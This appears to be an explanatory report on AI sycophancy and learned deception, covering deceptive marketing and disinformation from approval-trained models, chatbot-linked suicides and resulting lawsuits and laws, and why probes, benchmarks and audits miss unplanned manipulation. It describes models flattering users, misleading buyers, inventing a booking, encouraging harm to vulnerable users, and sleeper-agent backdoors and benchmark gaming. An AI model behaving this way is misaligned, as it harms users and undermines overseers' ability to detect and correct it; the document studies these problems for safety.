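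The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained Llama model won 56.3% of comparisons with its untrained version, where 50% would be an equal match. The deception figure is a rise in misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. The two figures come from different versions of the training.

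The most striking result, "188.6% more disinformation" on social media, refers to a rise in the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. But every other kind of harmful content measured rose in both models, even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

In a test with the Llama model, human buyers also preferred the trained version's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

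These results support the idea that competition for approval can increase deception without anyone asking for it, though the increases were mostly small. They provide little evidence about whether users would correct the problem, because El and Zou's customers never received the products. A real buyer who finds that a case advertised as silicone is plastic can return it and write a bad review, but a voter who believed a false statement about a candidate may never learn that it was false.

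The sales results also suggest that a company can sometimes be honest without giving up much. Training the Qwen model in the simpler way raised its share of misleading pitches from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model won only 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained version. A company in that position would lose almost nothing by removing the false claims, if it knew about them.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

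After the GPT-4o episode, developers had a strong reason to reduce sycophancy and publish the results. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its own targeted tests.

Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update. Their results were mixed. On requests for personal advice, GPT-5 was no more critical than GPT-4o. Both models gave about ten approving answers for every critical one, while people gave about two approving answers for every three critical ones.

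GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on statements about harmful acts, openly approving in about 4% of all its answers, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o. But open disapproval also fell, from 7% to about 3%, because GPT-5 usually took no clear side. OpenAI measured something different from Cheng and colleagues, so both results can be correct. A company can reduce the kind of sycophancy it tests for while another kind stays the same.

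In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported that in an independent test by UNESCO and University College London, users could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established scientific facts about the climate. Sharma and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness in 2023. The tests differ too much to show whether models have improved, but the problem remains after three years of criticism.

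This fault is easier to correct than most because anyone can look up the climate facts and repeat the test. Tests of personal advice are harder to agree on, because a developer could reasonably object that Reddit's verdict on a quarrel is only an opinion.

### Lawsuits, investigations and laws

Legal action has mostly followed deaths. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI, which offers AI companions. His mother sued the company that October. The parents of a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025 sued OpenAI that August, claiming that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. The Decoder reports that Google also faces a lawsuit from plaintiffs who blame Gemini for a man's suicide.

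In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The orders didn't require the companies to change their products. In December dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and delusional answers, and asked them to test for such answers before release and to allow independent audits.

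California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

The delays depend on where one starts counting. This table starts from the event that most clearly preceded each response.

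| Response | Counted from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins to withdraw the GPT-4o update | Start of the rollout | 4 days |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI | The death in April 2025 | 4 months |
| Lawsuit against Character.AI | The death in February 2024 | 8 months |
| Letter from attorneys general | GPT-4o's flattering versions of March and April 2025 | About 8 months |
| FTC orders | The death in February 2024 | About 18 months |
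| California's law takes effect | The death in February 2024 | 22 months |

This is fairly quick compared with the older institutions, since the fake accounts at Wells Fargo took 11 years to reach the newspapers, but slow compared with Christiano's 2021 story, in which AI transforms the whole world in about three years.

The legal responses also cover some harms better than others. The attorneys general addressed sycophancy directly, but in a letter that isn't binding. California's law deals mainly with suicide, minors and people who think they are talking to a person, and it doesn't require a chatbot to disagree with a user who is wrong.

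Telling people they are talking to AI would probably do little to reduce the effect of flattery. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave people identical advice and told them that either a person or an AI system had written it. People trusted the advice less when they thought AI had written it, but it had the same effect on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem. They recommend that regulators treat sycophancy as a separate category of harm and require tests before release. This would help most where users can't judge advice for themselves. But a company that has to pass a sycophancy test may train its models to do well on that test, a problem also seen with hospital and police targets. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping some of the questions secret and changing them often.

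### How fast different harms are likely to be corrected

Failures get corrected fastest when users notice them in ordinary use. A false booking, a program that crashes or absurd praise gives users an immediate reason to complain, and the company can restore an earlier model within days. Users can also switch to another product. However, a company may keep a flattering model for its other strengths, as OpenAI did when it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

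When a chatbot causes severe personal harm, correcting the problem takes months or years. Chat logs help because they preserve the advice word for word, so a court can read what the assistant told someone who later died. A patient seldom has such a complete record of what a doctor said. But a lawsuit usually needs an identifiable victim and a serious injury, and the court must still decide whether the chatbot caused the injury. Someone whose friendship ended after they followed bad advice has little reason to sue and could prove almost nothing.

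It is harder to predict how quickly companies will fix errors in medical, legal and financial advice. Professionals and researchers can check the answers, so tests can expose a model that is often wrong. An individual user may never learn that a particular answer was wrong, especially if they recover or make money anyway. A quick fix therefore depends on someone running the right test, and the warmth study shows that the usual tests can miss a large fall in accuracy.

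Some harms may go unnoticed. If an assistant made people slightly more certain that they were right in every quarrel, some apologies would never happen, and nobody would notice they were missing. Each user would see only a few disagreements that ended badly. Researchers could detect the effect only by comparing large groups of people over time, and they might not find a suitable comparison group if every popular assistant did the same thing.

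## 2024 to 2026: why tests for deliberate deception can miss unplanned manipulation

Users, courts and regulators mostly react after someone has been hurt. Developers could find misleading behaviour earlier by testing for it before release, and researchers have built several kinds of test for deception. Many of these tests look for signs of deliberate deception, which a model may not show if it learned to mislead people because they rewarded it for doing so.

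Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for a plan to mislead. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it represents its claim as false, or compare how it behaves when it appears to be observed with how it behaves when it appears not to be.

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* repeats an analogy from Cotra that shows what such tests can overlook. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are "saints" who want to help, some are "schemers" who want the money, and some are "sycophants" who want to please the child now, even if doing so causes harm later. A hidden camera might catch a schemer copying the keys to the safe, but it would show a sycophant behaving as usual.

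### Why the signs may be absent

A model may have no belief that contradicts what it tells people. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the model was seldom given enough of the story to determine the right answer. When it argued for the wrong one, it therefore probably had no internal representation of the correct answer that a test could detect.

A model can also mislead people while saying only true things. In Williams and colleagues' study, one simulated user asked whether online bingo was a safe way to relax after work. A reply could accurately describe the friendly chat rooms and low stakes but leave out the risk of addiction, and training in that setting rewarded such omissions.

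The model also does not need to behave differently when nobody is watching. If people like flattery, training on their approval makes flattery common, and the model will flatter testers and customers alike. The model that encouraged dependent users did treat people differently, but it was responding to who they were rather than to whether anyone was watching.

Unplanned manipulation can still leave some of these signs. The assistant that invents a flight booking has just received an error message that contradicts its claim, so a test for known falsehoods might well catch it.

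### A probe that caught planted flaws

As a language model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to use these activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is telling the truth.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from two short exchanges. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe was the difference between the model's activations in the two exchanges. They tested it on a sleeper agent, a model that some of them had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt.

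Wen and colleagues report the result as an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen flawed program a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would give 50%.

Wen and colleagues then tried a similar probe on their own RLHF model, replacing the simple difference with a small neural network. They searched over many settings, and the best score they found was "not much better than random guessing". They concluded that misleading behaviour that arises on its own can be inherently different from behaviour that researchers plant, so a method that detects one may fail on the other.

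The paper doesn't name the task in this test, but it mentions activations from correct and incorrect programs, which suggests the programming task. The task matters because Chandna and colleagues found that the training code shortened some inputs. In the reading task, most passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so a probe for what the model knew would have had little to detect. In the programming task, the code shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. Even if the inputs were shortened in the same way during the probe test, a probe that worked well on the other two thirds should have scored clearly above chance. The shortened inputs therefore weaken the inference somewhat but probably don't explain the probe's failure.

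A larger weakness is that the test treated every incorrect program as a case to detect. A model with seven billion parameters often writes a broken program by mistake, and it may have no internal signal that the program is wrong. The sleeper agent's flaws, by contrast, follow a trigger, which gives a probe something distinctive to find. So the experiment shows that this probe could not pick out the programs that misled people, but it provides little evidence about whether the model internally represented them as wrong.

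### When a failed probe is the wrong probe

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a poor score can mislead researchers about what a model knows. In the experiment's game, the prompt states a secret, either 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewarded a model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it lied to rivals every time.

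A probe trained only on conversations with allies got an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, far worse than chance. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored a perfect 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

With allies, the true answer is always the answer the game requires, so a probe trained on those conversations can learn to detect either. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned to detect the required answer will get the truth wrong nearly every time, even though a probe could still detect the truth.

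This doesn't directly explain Wen and colleagues' result, because their probe scored near chance, not near zero. It does show that a probe can fail because of the examples used to train it. The game is also very easy, since the prompt states the secret and the successful probe may just be detecting a stored copy of it.

Jayabahu's remedy is hard to apply to unplanned manipulation. Training a probe on both kinds of conversation requires examples of the model's lies with the correct answers attached, and a developer who hasn't noticed that the model misleads people doesn't have those examples. Training the model can also accidentally make a probe less reliable. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average score on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after training that didn't target the probes.

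### Where probes succeed

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results by training probes on 163,016 conversations of many kinds. They looked for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, which avoided the question of intent. They counted a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once they remove the pressure to say otherwise, or if the model must have learned it in training.

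Their most impressive test used two models that both denied having a hidden goal. One had been given the goal in training, so its denial was a lie, while the other's denial was true. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the conversations had the same form. The probe still separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. In a related test, the AUROC reached 99.7%.

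Even a probe this good raises many false alarms when lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would flag 94 of them along with 297 honest denials, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. The probe would still be useful, because a person could check 391 conversations far more easily than 10,000.

A probe like this could plausibly catch the invented flight booking. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the result of a tool call as an example of clear evidence, and their training data includes assistants that misreport what a tool did. Whether the model planned the lie or learned it as a habit doesn't matter, as long as its internal state still reflects the error.

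Hollinsworth and colleagues state that they don't try to detect misleading statements that are true. Filtering the training data pushed Williams and colleagues' booking assistant towards this kind of behaviour. It began to cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, which it can do without saying anything false. Honest mistakes, however convincing, also fall outside a test for knowing falsehoods.

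*Machine Bullshit* offers some evidence that models trained on approval keep track of the truth. It measured how closely a model's claims followed the facts in front of it, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). RLHF lowered the figure from 0.575 to 0.269. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test what the model believed. Its beliefs had not worsened as much as its claims, so most of the change was in what it reported rather than what it believed.

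In cases like that, a developer may not need a probe and could instead ask the model a neutral question about a product, then compare the answer with its replies to customers. This would have worked poorly for the reading model, which couldn't reliably produce the right answer in either setting.

Researchers can also train a probe to detect sycophancy itself, which doesn't require the model to know that its answer is wrong. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes for deception and sycophancy transfer better to new datasets if researchers first reduce the activations to a few dimensions that capture differences between personas. These probes learn from examples, so they will probably work best on kinds of sycophancy that researchers have already recognised.

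### Benchmarks that didn't move

A simpler approach is to give a model standard questions and score its answers. Williams and colleagues did this with the models they had trained on simulated users' ratings. One sycophancy benchmark consists of quiz questions, sometimes with a note that the user favours a particular answer. Another has the model comment on a poem or an argument that the user claims to like, dislike or have written. A toxicity benchmark tests whether the model completes unfinished sentences offensively.

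The training often made no difference to these scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting with 2% of users vulnerable, the differences from the original model disappeared. The trained model had learned to behave badly only with users like a gambler whose profile describes him as dependent on the chatbot, and none of the benchmarks includes such a user.

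Many sycophancy benchmarks count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count doesn't separate how far the user's opinion moves the model from how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. The study compared 13 versions of models from before and after the later stages of training, and found that these stages change the firmness far more than the user's influence.

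For example, suppose a user's objection always divides the odds a model gives the correct answer by three. A model that was 55% confident in that answer would drop to 29% and change its answer, while one that was 95% confident would drop to 86% and keep it. Only the first model would count as sycophantic on the benchmark, although the objection reduced both models' odds by the same factor. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by making it more confident, without making it any less responsive to pressure.

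### Reasoning that sounds kind

Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of planned manipulation in a therapy model trained on users of whom 10% were vulnerable. They let the model write private reasoning before each reply, which it had not done in training, and compared its reasoning when the same user was given two different sets of character traits.

When the model encouraged harmful behaviour, its reasoning almost always justified this as good for the user, even in cases the researchers had written to make that as hard as possible to justify. Sometimes it reached the justification by misreading the user's situation. Its reasoning almost never led it away from the harmful advice.

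The model rarely wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to harm the user, though a few examples did contain openly harmful motives. It quite often wrote that it would manipulate or deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Searching the reasoning for any willingness to mislead would therefore find more cases than searching for a wish to harm. Written reasoning is still worth reading, provided the reader doesn't treat good intentions as a sign of safety.

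The researchers called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct reasons for what they already want to do. They based this on reading examples, not on counting how often it happened. They also warned that written reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer. If it doesn't, neither the kind words nor the admissions of manipulation are good evidence of what the model intended.

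### Comparing approval with what turned out to be true

Wen and colleagues' main experiment detected the problem that their probe missed. Counting the wrong answers people accept directly measures the gap between approval and outcomes, so it works whether the model is lying, mistaken or merely persuasive.

The number of answers a developer needs depends on the size of the change. Suppose people accept a share p of the old model's wrong answers and a share q of the new model's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the developer needs roughly

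wrong answers per model = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

With the task-specific reward model, false approvals rose from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise that large takes about 64 wrong answers from each model. The table shows how that number grows for smaller rises from 41%, and the reading time at three minutes an answer.

| False approval rate of the new model | Wrong answers needed per model | Reading time for both models |
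|---|---|---|
| 65% | 64 | 6 hours |
| 51% | About 390 | 39 hours |
| 46% | About 1,540 | 154 hours |
| 43% | About 9,550 | 955 hours |

Evaluators who saw only wrong answers would soon learn to reject everything, so correct answers have to be mixed in. Adding an equal number doubles the time.

Before every release, a developer could run a test that detects a large rise, but probably not one that detects a rise of two points. Twelve updates that each added two points would take the rate from 41% to 65%, and a small test of each update against the previous one would probably miss most of those steps. The developer could avoid missing the total rise by also comparing each new model with one from a year or two earlier, which requires keeping old models and using similar evaluators each time.

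### Asking people later

Developers can also collect approval after people have experienced the consequences. Liang and colleagues tried this with simulated customers in *RLHS*, the 2025 study of shopping assistants, and it stopped an assistant from claiming that a product had a feature it lacked.

Hindsight helps only if enough people find out. Suppose every customer rates a false claim 9 and an honest answer 7 at the time of purchase. A month later, customers who have discovered that the claim was false lower their rating to 1. If a share d of them have discovered it,

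average later rating of the false claim = 9 − 8d

The false claim still scores higher than the honest answer unless more than a quarter of customers have discovered that it is false. If most buyers never use the feature, that many may not find out. The traveller whom the assistant talked out of a trip may never find out either, because someone who stays at home has no reason to check whether the booking tool was working.

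With real users, later ratings would help most when people come to regret following the assistant's advice. The people in Anthropic's study who had adopted a false belief would probably keep giving a thumbs-up as long as they held that belief.

Another option is to investigate a random sample of answers much more thoroughly than usual. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* suggests giving a model an extra penalty when such an audit finds an error that people would otherwise have believed. The model would then learn to satisfy the audits too, so a developer would need a second set of audits that never affects training.

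### Looking where the training happened

General benchmarks missed the harm in Williams and colleagues' models because they didn't include the users the models had learned to exploit. The researchers recommend checking replies to the kinds of messages that appeared in training. When a language model judged such replies, it recognised much of the harm in the therapy and political settings, but did worse in the booking and advice settings, where the harm was subtler.

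Random sampling can easily miss a problem that affects few people. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the assistant harms them in 80% of their conversations. A randomly chosen conversation then has a 1.6% chance of being harmful. If everyone has the same number of conversations,

chance of missing every case = (1 − 0.016)^(number of conversations checked)

An audit of 50 conversations misses every case 45% of the time. An audit of 200 misses every case about 4% of the time if the reviewer recognises each one, and 20% of the time if the reviewer recognises half of them. The larger audit would include only about three harmful conversations on average, which a busy team might dismiss as isolated mistakes.

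Audits are much more likely to find manipulation if they target vulnerable users. If the developer can find a group in which 20% of users are vulnerable, only about one in 6,000 audits of 50 conversations from that group would miss every case. A developer could look for such groups by comparing replies to the same message with different user profiles or memories attached, as Williams and colleagues did. Outsiders would find this hard because they don't have the training conversations. User profiles are also sensitive, and a system that identifies vulnerable people to protect them could be misused to exploit them.

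### Testing whole conversations

Some harm appears only after several exchanges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for harmful chatbot behaviour, includes 229 conversations in which the first violation came after the opening exchange. A test that scored only the first reply would have passed all of them. The researchers selected these conversations for that pattern, so the set doesn't show how common it is.

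*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots in longer conversations about mental health. A language model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. It held 810 conversations with the chatbots, each up to 10 exchanges long, and other models scored each chatbot reply for signs of risk.

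The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. Replies that would be supportive in most conversations became harmful when they kept reinforcing a particular user's problem. Simulated users without a vulnerability got less concerning replies to the same kinds of request. A test of single replies would miss this pattern, and the chatbots could produce it without a plan.

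In many conversations, the researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning for at least five exchanges, but only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

The rise over time is partly due to the method, because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure. Clinicians' ratings correlated only moderately with the automated scores (0.49), but two clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41), so the main difficulty may be that people disagree about what counts as harmful. Newer chatbots, except for Grok, generally did better than older ones, which suggests that developers can reduce these problems.

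Ten exchanges is still short compared with the weeks or months some people spent talking to GPT-4o before a crisis. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the models without the memory features that companies add, which would let a model adapt to one person over months. To study that adaptation, researchers would probably have to follow real users who agreed to take part.

### Outcomes that nobody can judge

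All these checks work only when someone can judge the outcome. A traveller can check a booking, and a clinician can assess a reply to someone with delusions. But nobody has an established answer to whether a year of conversations has improved someone's political views, or whether the factories in Christiano's 2021 story are safe.

Probes might help in some of these cases. If a model internally represents a plan as dangerous but describes it as safe, a probe could reveal the mismatch even when people can't recognize the danger themselves. But researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know. They would then have to trust it on questions whose answers they can't check, and where training may have changed what the probe detects.
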